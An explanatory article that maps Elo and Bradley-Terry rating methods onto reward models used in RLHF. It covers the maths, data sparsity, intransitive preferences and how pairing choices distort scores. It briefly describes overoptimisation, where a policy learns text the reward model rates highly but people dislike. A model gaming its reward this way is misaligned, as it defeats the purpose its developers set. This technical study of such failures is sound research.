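# Lessons from competitive rating systems for reward models built on pairwise comparisons

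## How match results become ratings and comparisons become rewards

A rating system turns the results of games into one number per player, so that the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. Chess federations run the best-known examples. In 1960 the United States Chess Federation adopted the system of Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, and the world federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. Football's governing body, online games and public leaderboards of AI models now use variants of Elo's system.

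A reward model does a similar job for text. It is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers fit it to judgments of the form "response A is better than response B", then use its scores to train a language model in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ratings and rewards usually rest on the same statistical model, so the problems rating officials have met over several decades are a plausible guide to the problems of reward models, though how good a guide depends on how closely the two procedures match.

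### The Bradley-Terry model

The shared model began with chess, when the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rank players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (Zermelo, 1929) gives every player a positive strength. A player of strength u beats a player of strength v with probability u/(u + v), and the best estimates are the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Statisticians overlooked the paper until the mid-1960s, when the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser drew attention to it, as David and Edwards (2001) recount in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had independently published the same formula in 1952, and it now carries their names. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* also lists uses outside sport, in food technology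 and marketing research, where tasters and shoppers do the judging.

Bradley and Terry advised working with the logarithms of the strengths, which, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes, "occur on a linear scale". Write a and b for the logarithms of u and v, and call them scores. Then

P(A beats B) = u / (u + v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)) = σ(a − b),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equivalently, a − b is the log-odds of a win for A, the logarithm of P/(1 − P). A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

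One common way to derive the Bradley-Terry curve is to assume that each player's performance on the day is the player's score plus random noise, and that the better performance wins. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that noise from the Gumbel distribution gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, while Gaussian noise gives a slightly different curve, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects further derivations and proves that, under plausible constraints, the Bradley-Terry model maximises an explicit measure of simplicity. That is a good reason to try the model first, but it is not evidence that players or judges behave as the formula requires.

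Suppose judges comparing three responses prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. These preferences are transitive if judges prefer A to C more than half the time. The formula also requires them to be additive, which means the log-odds of A beating C must equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. A 70% rate corresponds to log-odds of about 0.85, and two of these sum to 1.69, so A must beat C 84% of the time.

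If judges instead prefer A to C only 60% of the time, the preferences are still transitive, but no three Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these percentages. When each pair comes up equally often, the best fit predicts roughly 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C. The order is right, but every probability is off by about ten percentage points. The fit also depends on how often each pair is compared. If judges preferred C to A, the three preferences would form a cycle, and even the order would be arbitrary.

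### Elo's update and one worked game

Zermelo's method needs all the results at once. A federation wants a rule that it can apply after each event, and preferably one that players can check for themselves. Elo's rule is

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result).

The actual result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. In the most common version today, the expected result is the Bradley-Terry probability with ratings on a stretched scale, 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and one unit of log-odds equals about 174 points.

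A player rated 1600 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1500. With K = 20, a win raises the player's rating by 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points, while a loss lowers it by 12.8 and a draw by 2.8. If both players have the same K, the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Ratings therefore change much more after an upset than after an expected win.

The constant K, or K-factor, sets how far one result can move a rating. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for players who have reached 2400. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the number of games a rating needs to settle is inversely proportional to K, while the variance of the settled rating is proportional to K. At K = 20, settling takes roughly 70 to 104 games.

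Practitioners have mostly regarded the Elo update rule as sensible feedback that needs no probability model. Statisticians see it as stochastic gradient ascent, a standard estimation method that takes one result at a time and moves the ratings a small step in the direction that makes that result more probable. Szczecinski proves that the rule matches this method if and only if the expected result follows the logistic curve. Elo's 1978 book used the Gaussian curve, so his original system was a close approximation to the method. Olesker-Taylor (2024) shows in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* that the logistic version, despite its simplicity, learns the true Bradley-Terry scores at a rate competitive with the best known methods.

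### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

The classic recipe for RLHF comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lays out its stages. Developers start with a base model, which only continues text, and train it on about 10,000 example answers until it replies to questions. The model then writes several responses to each prompt, and judges rank them. InstructGPT's developers collected 4 to 9 responses for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of 4 responses yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of 9 yields 36.

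Developers then build the reward model, usually by attaching a small output layer to the language model they already have. This layer converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They train the reward model on the pairs, commonly in a single pass over the data, because more passes tend to overfit.

In the last stage the language model becomes the policy, the model under training, seen as a distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. InstructGPT's developers used 31,000 prompts here. The quantity to maximise is

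average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the initial model, and β sets how strongly that change is penalised. Without this penalty, the policy soon starts producing text that the reward model scores highly but people do not like, which is known as overoptimisation.

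This objective depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, because it weighs each gain in reward against the divergence required. The ten-point errors in the example of A, B and C would therefore change how strongly the policy favours A. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, which is enough for drawing ten candidates and keeping the best, but not for this objective.

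RLHF no longer dominates the training of language models as it did in 2023. Lambert describes it as one of several components, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and the distillation of specialist models into one model. Developers still use preference reward models for qualities that no program can check. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, ends with a stage that combines rewards from preference models with rewards for checkable answers.

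### Why the reward model's gradient is Elo's update

Let x be a prompt, y⁺ the response that the judge preferred, y⁻ the one the judge rejected, and r(x, y) the reward model's score. The Bradley-Terry probability of the judge's actual verdict is

p = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

and the loss for that comparison is −log p. A verdict to which the reward model had given 64% costs 0.45. The opposite verdict on the same pair would have cost 1.02. Minimising the average loss over the data set is maximum likelihood, Zermelo's method with a network in place of a list of strengths.

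The slope of −log p with respect to the winner's score is −(1 − p), and with respect to the loser's score it is 1 − p. One gradient step of size η, taken on the scores themselves, therefore gives

r(x, y⁺) ← r(x, y⁺) + η (1 − p)
r(x, y⁻) ← r(x, y⁻) − η (1 − p).

The winner's actual result is 1 and the expected result is p, so this is Elo's update with η in place of K. The two differ only in units. Ratings are 174 times as large as log-odds, so K = 174η, and K = 20 corresponds to an η of about 0.115. In the game between 1600 and 1500, the winner gains 0.115 × 0.36, or 0.041 units of log-odds, which is again 7.2 points. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (Király and Qian, 2017) describes Elo's system as a one-layer neural network with K as its learning rate.

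| Competitive rating | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Player | Response to a given prompt |
| Game | Comparison by a judge |
| Rating | Reward |
| K-factor | Step size |
| Matchmaking | Choice of pairs to compare |
| Rating list | Reward model |

Both fields have tried to account for how decisive a win is. Some sports ratings count the margin of victory as well as the win. The developers of Meta's Llama 2 had judges say how much better the preferred response was, then subtracted a margin from the score difference inside σ so that a clear preference required a wider gap. Lambert reports that the developers of Llama 3 dropped this term after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

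### Where the correspondence fails

The largest difference, which the last row of the table does not make obvious, is the number of comparisons behind each score. A rating list gives each player a separate number, based on hundreds of games. Sun and colleagues give figures for Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous AI models: 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. They note that a typical reward-model data set has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response is compared once. InstructGPT's rankings compared each response with 3 to 8 others, but only with answers to the same prompt. In theory, estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. With only one comparison each, all responses in an Elo list with K = 20 and a common starting rating would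 end ten points above or below that rating.

Reward models work only because they compute the score from features of the text. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* describes an earlier use of this idea, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that A. Springall proposed in 1973. In that version, the logarithm of each strength is a weighted sum of measured properties, so an analyst can rate a team before its first match. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network and the measured properties with the network's own representation of the text.

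The gradient then has a further factor. A training step changes the network's weights, and the weights determine every score at once. For some third response z, the score changes by approximately

η (1 − p) × ∇r(z) · ( ∇r(y⁺) − ∇r(y⁻) ),

where ∇r stands for the direction in weight space that raises a given score fastest. The surprise term 1 − p is still Elo's. The rest depends on how similar z is, in the network's representation, to the winner and to the loser. If a judge prefers a short, polite answer to a long one, the scores of other short, polite answers will tend to rise, whether or not anyone would prefer them. In chess, a result between two players leaves everyone else's rating alone.

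Sun and colleagues give a partial guarantee for this kind of generalisation. They prove that the error in a network's predicted preference probabilities shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is a smooth function of a fixed representation of the text. The guaranteed rate slows as the number of dimensions in that representation grows. Language models use thousands of dimensions, so the bound is almost uninformative for data sets of realistic size unless the true reward is extremely smooth. The bound also applies only to pairs like those in the training data, and a policy's responses later in training may not resemble them.

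A second difference is that a chess player has one rating against all opponents, while a response has a score only relative to its prompt, because judges normally compare two answers to the same question. Adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the loss unchanged, because it cancels out of each difference. Chess results therefore leave one constant undetermined for the whole list, whereas a reward model's data leave one undetermined for every prompt, and the values of these constants depend on how the network happens to generalise. In rating terms, InstructGPT's data consisted of about 33,000 separate pools (sets of competitors who play only one another), with 4 to 9 players in each. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses across prompts and find no inherent advantage in staying within one, though judges would then have to decide, for example, whether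 a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof.

Prompts also differ in how hard they are to judge. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likens using one reward model for all domains to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. For the same gap in quality, the better response may win 95% of comparisons in arithmetic but 60% in poetry, and the usual loss has no term for this difference. Sun proposes learning a second quantity, the noise in judgments of each response, and dividing the score difference by it, whereas common practice sets this noise to 1 everywhere.

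Chess results vary because two players can play a different game each time they meet, whereas two responses are fixed texts. In the interpretation that Sun and colleagues describe, the randomness comes from the judges. Each judge adds a personal bias to the true value of each response, and the Bradley-Terry formula follows if the differences between these biases have a logistic distribution. About 64% of judges would then choose a response whose reward is 0.58 higher than its rival's. This gap could reflect a mild preference that nearly every judge wavers over or a firm split between two camps.

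Finally, a policy is trained by gradient steps to increase the reward model's score, while chess players ordinarily raise their ratings by winning games. An overrated player soon loses enough games to bring the rating back down. When the reward model overrates a kind of response, training makes that response more common, and no judge checks the new responses to correct the score. Sun lists this loss of error correction among the differences from chess. Developers can restore some of it by gathering new comparisons on the policy's latest responses, and Lambert reports that leading models now go through many rounds of training. Within a round, the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes.

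## Choosing which responses to compare

The developers of a reward model choose which pairs of responses a judge sees, just as the organisers of a chess tournament choose the pairings. Some choices leave the scores undetermined or infinite. Others give finite scores, but those scores would have been different, and the responses sometimes ranked differently, if the same judges had seen other pairs.

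### When results determine the scores

L. R. Ford settled the first problem in 1957. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) restates his condition that the fit gives finite scores if and only if there is no way to divide the players into two groups so that one won every game against the other. If the two groups never met, the condition fails trivially, and the results can't determine the gap between them, because adding any constant to one group's scores changes no prediction about a game that took place. If they met and one group always won, raising the winners' scores always makes the results more probable, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

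One can check a set of results by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of every game. If arrows lead from X to Y and back, perhaps through other players, the fitted probability that X beats Y lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only from X to Y, the fitted probability is exactly 1. If they lead in neither direction, every probability fits the data equally well. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a connected pool is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for the data to determine the probability for every pair. For example, if X and Y have each played only Z, and both won, the pool is connected, but the fitted ratings of X and Y are both infinitely far above Z's and the data cannot order X and Y.

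Over time, a leaderboard can lose the comparisons that connect its models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena's practice of retiring models, which prevents new models from being compared with them. In a simulation, Bradley-Terry scores recovered the true order from a dense set of pairings but misplaced four models when the pairings were sparse.

Chess officials see one-sided results mostly among newcomers, some of whom win all their first games. Since 2024, FIDE has added two fictitious draws against an 1800-rated opponent to each newcomer's results, according to the blogger vladchess in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*. Without these draws, the logistic formula would give an infinite rating to a newcomer who beats five opponents rated 1800. With them, the newcomer has 6 points out of 7, which means odds of six to one and a rating of about 2111.

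### Why reward models stay finite

Preference data almost never meet Ford's condition. When a judge ranks several responses without ties, the top response beats all the others, so every prompt in a data set like InstructGPT's has a response that won every comparison. When each prompt has only two responses, compared once, each pool consists of a single game. If every response's score could vary independently, the best fit would put an infinite gap between the two responses in each pair and leave the gaps between prompts undetermined.

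*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. With probability 0.27, the third response wins that comparison, and the best fit then places it infinitely far above the first. No KL penalty of fixed strength can offset an infinite reward, so the policy ends up writing only the third response, whose true reward is 0. Collecting more data helps if every pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed, but not if coverage stays this uneven. For any sample size above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-response problem in which the fit is arbitrarily bad with probability at least 9%.

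In practice, training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. If two players start with equal ratings and Elo's rule is applied repeatedly to a single win, with K = 20, the gap between them is 20 points after one pass, about 530 after 100 passes and about 940 after 1,000. The gap can grow without limit, but only with the logarithm of the number of passes. Training for a single pass, as is common with reward models, therefore acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely.

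Softer labels limit the fit more directly. If developers record a win as 0.9 instead of 1, the best-fitting gap for that pair is 2.2 units of log-odds, or 382 points, however long they train. Zhu and colleagues instead change the labels during training. In every pass, they update the reward model and also shift each label towards the model's current prediction. When a pair has many comparisons, the reward model reaches the observed win rate before the labels change much, while the label of a pair compared only once moves towards 0.5. In their experiments, this improved reward training for both simple tables of scores and neural networks.

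Shared features also help keep the scores finite. Butler and Whelan treat Ford's condition as a special case of a rule for logistic regression: finite estimates fail to exist when some setting of the parameters scores the winner at least as high as the loser in every comparison, and higher in at least one. If the score is a weighted sum of a few features, disagreement among verdicts usually rules out such a setting. For example, short answers win some comparisons and lose others, so the weight on length stays finite. Disagreement doesn't have this effect on a network large enough to reproduce every verdict in its training set, including the accidental ones. Its scores stay finite only because of early stopping, softer labels or an explicit penalty.

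### When the pairings decide the order

Suppose now that results are plentiful and every score is finite. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, any connected set of pairings leads to the same scores, and the choice of pairs affects only how quickly and precisely the scores are estimated. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2026) proves that with uniformly random pairings, the average error of settled Elo ratings is at most proportional to √K for small K. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that if the model is false because the true log-odds are not additive, the final ratings depend on who plays whom.

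By final ratings they mean the point at which no rating is expected to change. Let P(i, j) be the true probability that i beats j, and let Q(i, j) be the selection distribution, the frequency with which i and j meet. The final ratings r then satisfy, for every player i,

Σⱼ Q(i, j) × [ P(i, j) − σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) ] = 0.

Ratings settle where each player's predicted wins equal the player's expected wins against the opponents that player actually meets. Hamilton and colleagues show that exactly one set of ratings meets this condition, up to a constant added to every rating, if and only if the pairings connect the whole pool. Ratings therefore settle even when preferences form a cycle, and an official who watches only the ratings won't notice the cycle.

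The proof that ratings depend on the schedule uses the sparsest schedules that still connect every player. For m players, such a schedule has m − 1 pairings and no loops, and is called a spanning tree. The ratings fit a spanning tree exactly, so the gap between two players who meet equals their true log-odds, and the gap between any other two is the sum of the log-odds along the only path between them. If the log-odds are not additive, some two players are connected by two paths with different sums. A tree containing one path gives these players a different gap from a tree containing the other. Schedules that mix the two trees give ratings in between.

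Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of 147, 147 and 70 points. The table gives the final ratings, with the average set to zero.

| Pairs compared | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | +147 | 0 | −147 | A, B, C |
| A–C and B–C only | −96 | +122 | −26 | B, C, A |
| A–B and A–C only | +26 | −122 | +96 | C, A, B |
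| All three equally often | +23 | 0 | −23 | A, B, C |
| A–C half the time, the others a quarter each | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tied |

The first schedule puts A 294 points above C, although C wins 60% of their direct comparisons. The second puts A last. If A–C comparisons make up more than half of the total and the other two pairs split the rest equally, the order becomes C, B, A. Players who can choose their own opponents can exploit the way ratings depend on the schedule.

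The theorem does not require a cycle. In the earlier example, preferences are transitive and A beats C 60% of the time, yet A's lead over C is 70 points when measured directly and 294 points when measured through B. Whether or not true cycles are common, milder departures from additivity occur in large data sets. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, a lead of 105 points. Their results against shared opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3%, or a lead of 73 points. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). The suggested explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote.

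The order of the leaderboard barely changes when Bakshi and colleagues correct for this. The effect could matter more for a reward model, because RLHF also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Preference data often mix pairs of responses from a single policy, which are close relatives, with pairs from different models. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that judges separate close relatives more sharply. If that also holds for responses, a data set made mostly of same-policy pairs would yield wider gaps for the same differences in quality.

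### When the policy chooses the pairs

Developers of reward models commonly draw both responses from a policy π, so the policy sets the selection distribution, and responses i and j are compared with a frequency proportional to π(i) × π(j). Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove the counterpart of the Elo theorem for this case in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They show that the best Bradley-Terry reward model satisfies the same balance condition: each response's predicted win rate against responses drawn from π equals its true win rate against them. Their Theorem 2 states that if this reward model predicts even one pair wrongly, there is another policy that produces the same responses at different frequencies and whose best reward model has different gaps between rewards.

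The proof takes a pair of responses, y and y′, for which the reward model predicts the wrong win probability. It makes y′ more frequent and halves the frequency of every other response. Before the change, y's true average win rate equaled the model's prediction. Both averages now give more weight to comparisons with y′, where the true and predicted probabilities differ, so they can no longer be equal, and the old rewards are no longer the best fit.

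The example of A, B and C shows how large the change can be. A policy that writes B 90% of the time, and A and C 5% each, produces few A–C pairs, so its comparisons resemble the first row of the table. The best fit puts A 257 points above C, with B halfway between. A policy that mostly writes A produces the third row, with C on top, and one that mostly writes C produces the second, with B on top. If developers refit the reward model after each round and the KL penalty is weak, the policy moves from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B. Each refit correctly ranks a response that beats the current favourite on top, but the policy keeps cycling. If developers do not refit, the policy stops at A, because the reward model still measures how responses fare against a policy that mostly wrote B.

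Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Munos and colleagues give every response its own score and attribute the problem to the Bradley-Terry formula. Ackermann and colleagues accept the formula but assume that the network cannot represent human rewards exactly. The parameters that best fit the initial policy's responses then generally differ from those that best fit a later policy's responses, even with unlimited data from the initial policy. If the formula and the network were both exactly right, a changing policy could still expose errors due to small samples, but a large enough data set would remove them.

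Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old ones. Each comparison counts in proportion to

[ π_now(y⁺) × π_now(y⁻) ] / [ π_start(y⁺) × π_start(y⁻) ],

where every probability is conditional on the prompt. If the current policy is twice as likely as the initial one to write each of the two responses, their comparison counts four times. Retraining after every policy update would cost too much, so they do it in stages. In experiments on summarisation and on a chatbot task, the final policies were better than those from standard RLHF. The guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows, however, and when the policy begins to write responses unlike any in the data, the old verdicts contain little evidence to reweight.

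Neither remedy stops the rotation among A, B and C, because in that case the best-fitting scores themselves keep changing. Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a pairwise preference model, whose correct output for a given pair does not depend on how often that pair comes up.

Differences between users are one reason to expect such failures. Even if each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, the average over users with different tastes generally does not. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. For RLHF with a KL penalty, this ratio can grow exponentially with the sharpness of users' preferences, or without bound, depending on how developers sample the pairs. Under the approach of Munos and colleagues, it grows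 only linearly, however developers sample the pairs. Typical losses may be much smaller.

### Separate leagues

When two groups of players seldom meet, ratings can be accurate within each group but wrong between the groups. The blogger vladchess gives a hypothetical example of a Dane and a Sri Lankan who are both rated 1800, though one would win nine games out of ten, which would mean a true gap of 382 points. vladchess also compared FIDE's June 2025 list with the same players' ratings under a rival system, URS, for every federation with at least 500 players on both lists. Players from some federations were rated systematically higher on FIDE's list, and players from others systematically lower. This shows that the two systems disagree by country, but not that URS is right.

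Results from mixed tournaments also suggest that players with the same rating can differ in strength between countries. At the 2024 Sunway Sitges open in Spain, vladchess counted about 20 Indian players rated below 2000, and only one finished below their starting rank. Players who travel abroad may be stronger than others with the same rating at home, so the example probably overstates the national difference. The grandmaster and economist David Smerdon attributes such gaps to the cost of submitting tournaments to FIDE, which leaves poorer federations with few rated events. Vladchess gives more weight to the number of active young players.

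A wrong offset is slow to correct. When both players have the same K, a game within a federation leaves the federation's total unchanged, so only games between federations can move the offset. Suppose two federations of 1,000 players each have equal average ratings but a true difference of 200 points. Correcting the ratings means moving 100,000 points from the weaker federation to the stronger one. With K = 20, a game between equally rated players from the two federations moves about 5.2 points on average at first, and less as the error shrinks. The correction therefore takes more than 19,000 games between the federations.

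*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that prompts are the extreme case of separate leagues, each with its own arbitrary zero level. These zero levels don't affect the optimal policy under the RLHF objective. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to its initial probability times e^(reward/β), so a constant added to every reward for one prompt cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The constants do matter when developers compare scores across prompts, for example when they discard all training examples below a fixed score or treat a higher average reward on a new set of prompts as progress.

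### Comparisons across prompts

Judges could connect the leagues by comparing responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless data sets, each of which has about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. Six language models wrote ten responses to each training prompt. An existing reward model supplied the true rewards, and simulated judges compared the responses, making random errors more often when two rewards were close. In the main experiment, the judges made 40,000 comparisons, either between two responses to the same prompt or between responses to two randomly chosen prompts. A new reward model trained on these comparisons then picked the response it rated highest out of 500 for each test prompt. Sun and colleagues measured the new model's quality by the true reward of its picks.

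Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. Sun and colleagues call the improvement substantial, though they show its size only in charts. To find the cause, they varied how different the two responses to one prompt were. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, same-prompt training often produced a reward model whose picks were barely better than the language model's ordinary output, while cross-prompt comparisons helped greatly. When they paired the best response with the worst, most of the advantage disappeared, but cross-prompt comparisons did no evident harm. Randomly drawn pairs, which developers usually have, were about as close in reward as the middle-ranked ones.

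Sun and colleagues attribute the gain from comparing across prompts to wider gaps in reward, because judges label pairs with wider gaps correctly more often. Aligning the zero levels of different prompts cannot explain the gain, since the test compares only responses to the same prompt. In their theoretical example, judges label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly at a baseline spread of rewards and 84.3% when the variance is ten times as large. They prove that comparing across prompts raises the share of correct labels if two conditions hold. Rewards for every prompt must follow the same symmetric, single-peaked curve, differing only in centre and width, and judges' accuracy must rise with the reward gap at a diminishing rate.

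In chess, an even match is the most informative about the difference between two players' separate ratings. A reward model instead estimates the weights of features that many responses share, so a larger difference in a feature is more informative about its weight, until the result becomes a foregone conclusion. For a score that depends on a single feature, a short calculation shows that the most informative comparison is one the better response wins about 92% of the time. But Sun and colleagues' error bound for reward differences loosens when gaps are very wide and win probabilities approach 0 or 1, for the same reason that one-sided results produce infinite scores.

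The simulated judges had an advantage over people because their verdicts came from a function that already assigns comparable numbers to answers to different questions. If the developers of that function trained it only on same-prompt pairs, its offsets between prompts are arbitrary, and the judges reproduced them. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) lists two assumptions that human cross-prompt judgments would need: that people judge by a single scale of value, and that this scale varies smoothly enough from prompt to prompt for a verdict on one to be informative about another. The second assumption probably holds for a reworded question but may not hold for two unrelated questions. Developers who doubt that it holds can look for wider gaps between responses to the same prompt, for example by pairing responses from models of different quality, although this again changes the selection distribution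 and, where preferences are not additive, the scores.

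## Testing whether one score per response is enough

When preferences are not additive, a reward model's scores depend on which pairs its developers chose to compare. Developers can test whether a judge's preferences are additive by taking a few responses to one prompt and having the judge compare every pair many times. The calculation is short, but the test needs far more labels per pair than ordinary preference data contain.

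### Splitting a table of win rates

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, worked out the test for game-playing programs. Convert each win rate into log-odds and put the results in a square table, with A's log-odds against B in row A and column B. The average of each row, counting zero for a player against itself, is that player's score. Subtracting the score differences from the table leaves the cyclic component, the part that no single scores can reproduce. It is zero everywhere if and only if, for every three players,

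log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C) + log-odds(C beats A) = 0.

In a slightly noisy game of rock-paper-scissors where the usual winner wins 90% of the time, each row of the log-odds table contains +2.20, −2.20 and 0. (At 100%, the log-odds would be infinite.) All three scores are therefore zero, and the whole table is cyclic. Single scores predict a 50% win probability in every game.

Most tables combine an overall ranking with some cyclic preferences. The cycle from the previous section, with preferences of 70%, 70% and 60%, has row averages of 0.15 for A, 0 for B and −0.15 for C.

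| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds | Score difference | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 70% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.70 |

With three players, the cyclic component has the same size for every pair, one third of the sum of the log-odds around the loop. Here it accounts for 92% of the table's total squared log-odds. The row averages differ slightly from Bradley-Terry scores, which match expected wins instead of average log-odds and would give A a score of 0.13. The two methods agree when the log-odds are additive, and the loop test doesn't depend on either.

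An auditor of a reward model needs one more step, because the network can also be wrong about preferences that are perfectly additive. The auditor can fit a free score to each response using only the repeated comparisons. Any mismatch between these scores and the comparisons, beyond sampling error, is non-additivity. Any difference between the free scores and the network's scores is network error, which better data or a larger network may reduce.

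### A wrong order without a cycle

The cyclic component can be large even when the preferences contain no cycle. If the 60% preference in the mixed table favoured A over C instead, the component would still be 0.43 for each pair. It would reduce A's lead over C from 0.84 to 0.41 but not reverse it, so the preferences would be transitive.

A single score per player can get the order wrong even when one player beats all the others, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. In their examples, the best player narrowly beats both others, and the second-best easily beats the weakest. If A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time, A should rank first. But when all pairs meet equally often, Elo ranks players by total wins, and B's wins over C put B 77 points above A. Elo then predicts that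 B will win 61% of its games against A, although B actually wins 45%. A reward model with this fault would train a policy towards the response that most judges like less.

Vadori and Savani (2023) propose a way to recover the right order while keeping one score per player in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*. They shrink the differences between winning margins before fitting Elo ratings, then reverse the transformation to get predictions. With enough shrinking, a 55% preference counts almost as much as a 95% one, so the order depends almost entirely on who beats whom. They prove that this works for every transitive game without ties. With noisy data, however, a mistaken majority in a near tie does almost as much damage as a mistake about a lopsided pair.

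### What games show

Some real players form cycles. Among the Go programs that Balduzzi and colleagues examined, a version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy-network version beat the commercial program Zen every time, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

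Cycles among human players seem to depend on skill. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) analyses over a billion online games and finds that non-transitivity varies with rating and that players tend to progress more slowly at ratings where it is high. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of xiangqi (Chinese chess), finds the most cycles at middle ratings and fewer towards the top and bottom.

Bertrand and colleagues studied strong chess players, using 4.7 million Lichess games in which players rated at least 2400 met opponents rated at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, they found chess fully transitive. StarCraft II, a strategy game, was less transitive than chess even when they required more than 200 games per pair. This doesn't settle whether chess is transitive among ordinary players, because opponents who meet 80 times in ten months are an unusual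 sample and the xiangqi results suggest that strong players produce few cycles.

A low rate of cycles among existing players is also weak evidence about what a determined search could find. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that opponents they had trained against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, won more than 97% of their games against it. Human amateurs can beat these opponents, and KataGo beats the amateurs. No rating list would have revealed this cycle before the opponents were trained. Policy training is also a search, so a test on responses that a policy already writes may miss the cycles that matter later.

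### Where cycles in preferences come from

The classic evidence that one person's preferences can form a cycle comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 offered people pairs of gambles. The gambles formed a series in which the prize fell slightly and the chance of winning rose slightly at each step. Tversky screened 18 people, kept the 8 who seemed most likely to show cycles, and gave them each pair 20 times. They mostly chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance of winning between the first and last, which completes a cycle.

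Critics questioned the statistical analysis more than the pattern of choices. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the results in 1985 with a more suitable test and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight people. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that such choices are mostly consistent with people wavering between several transitive rankings.

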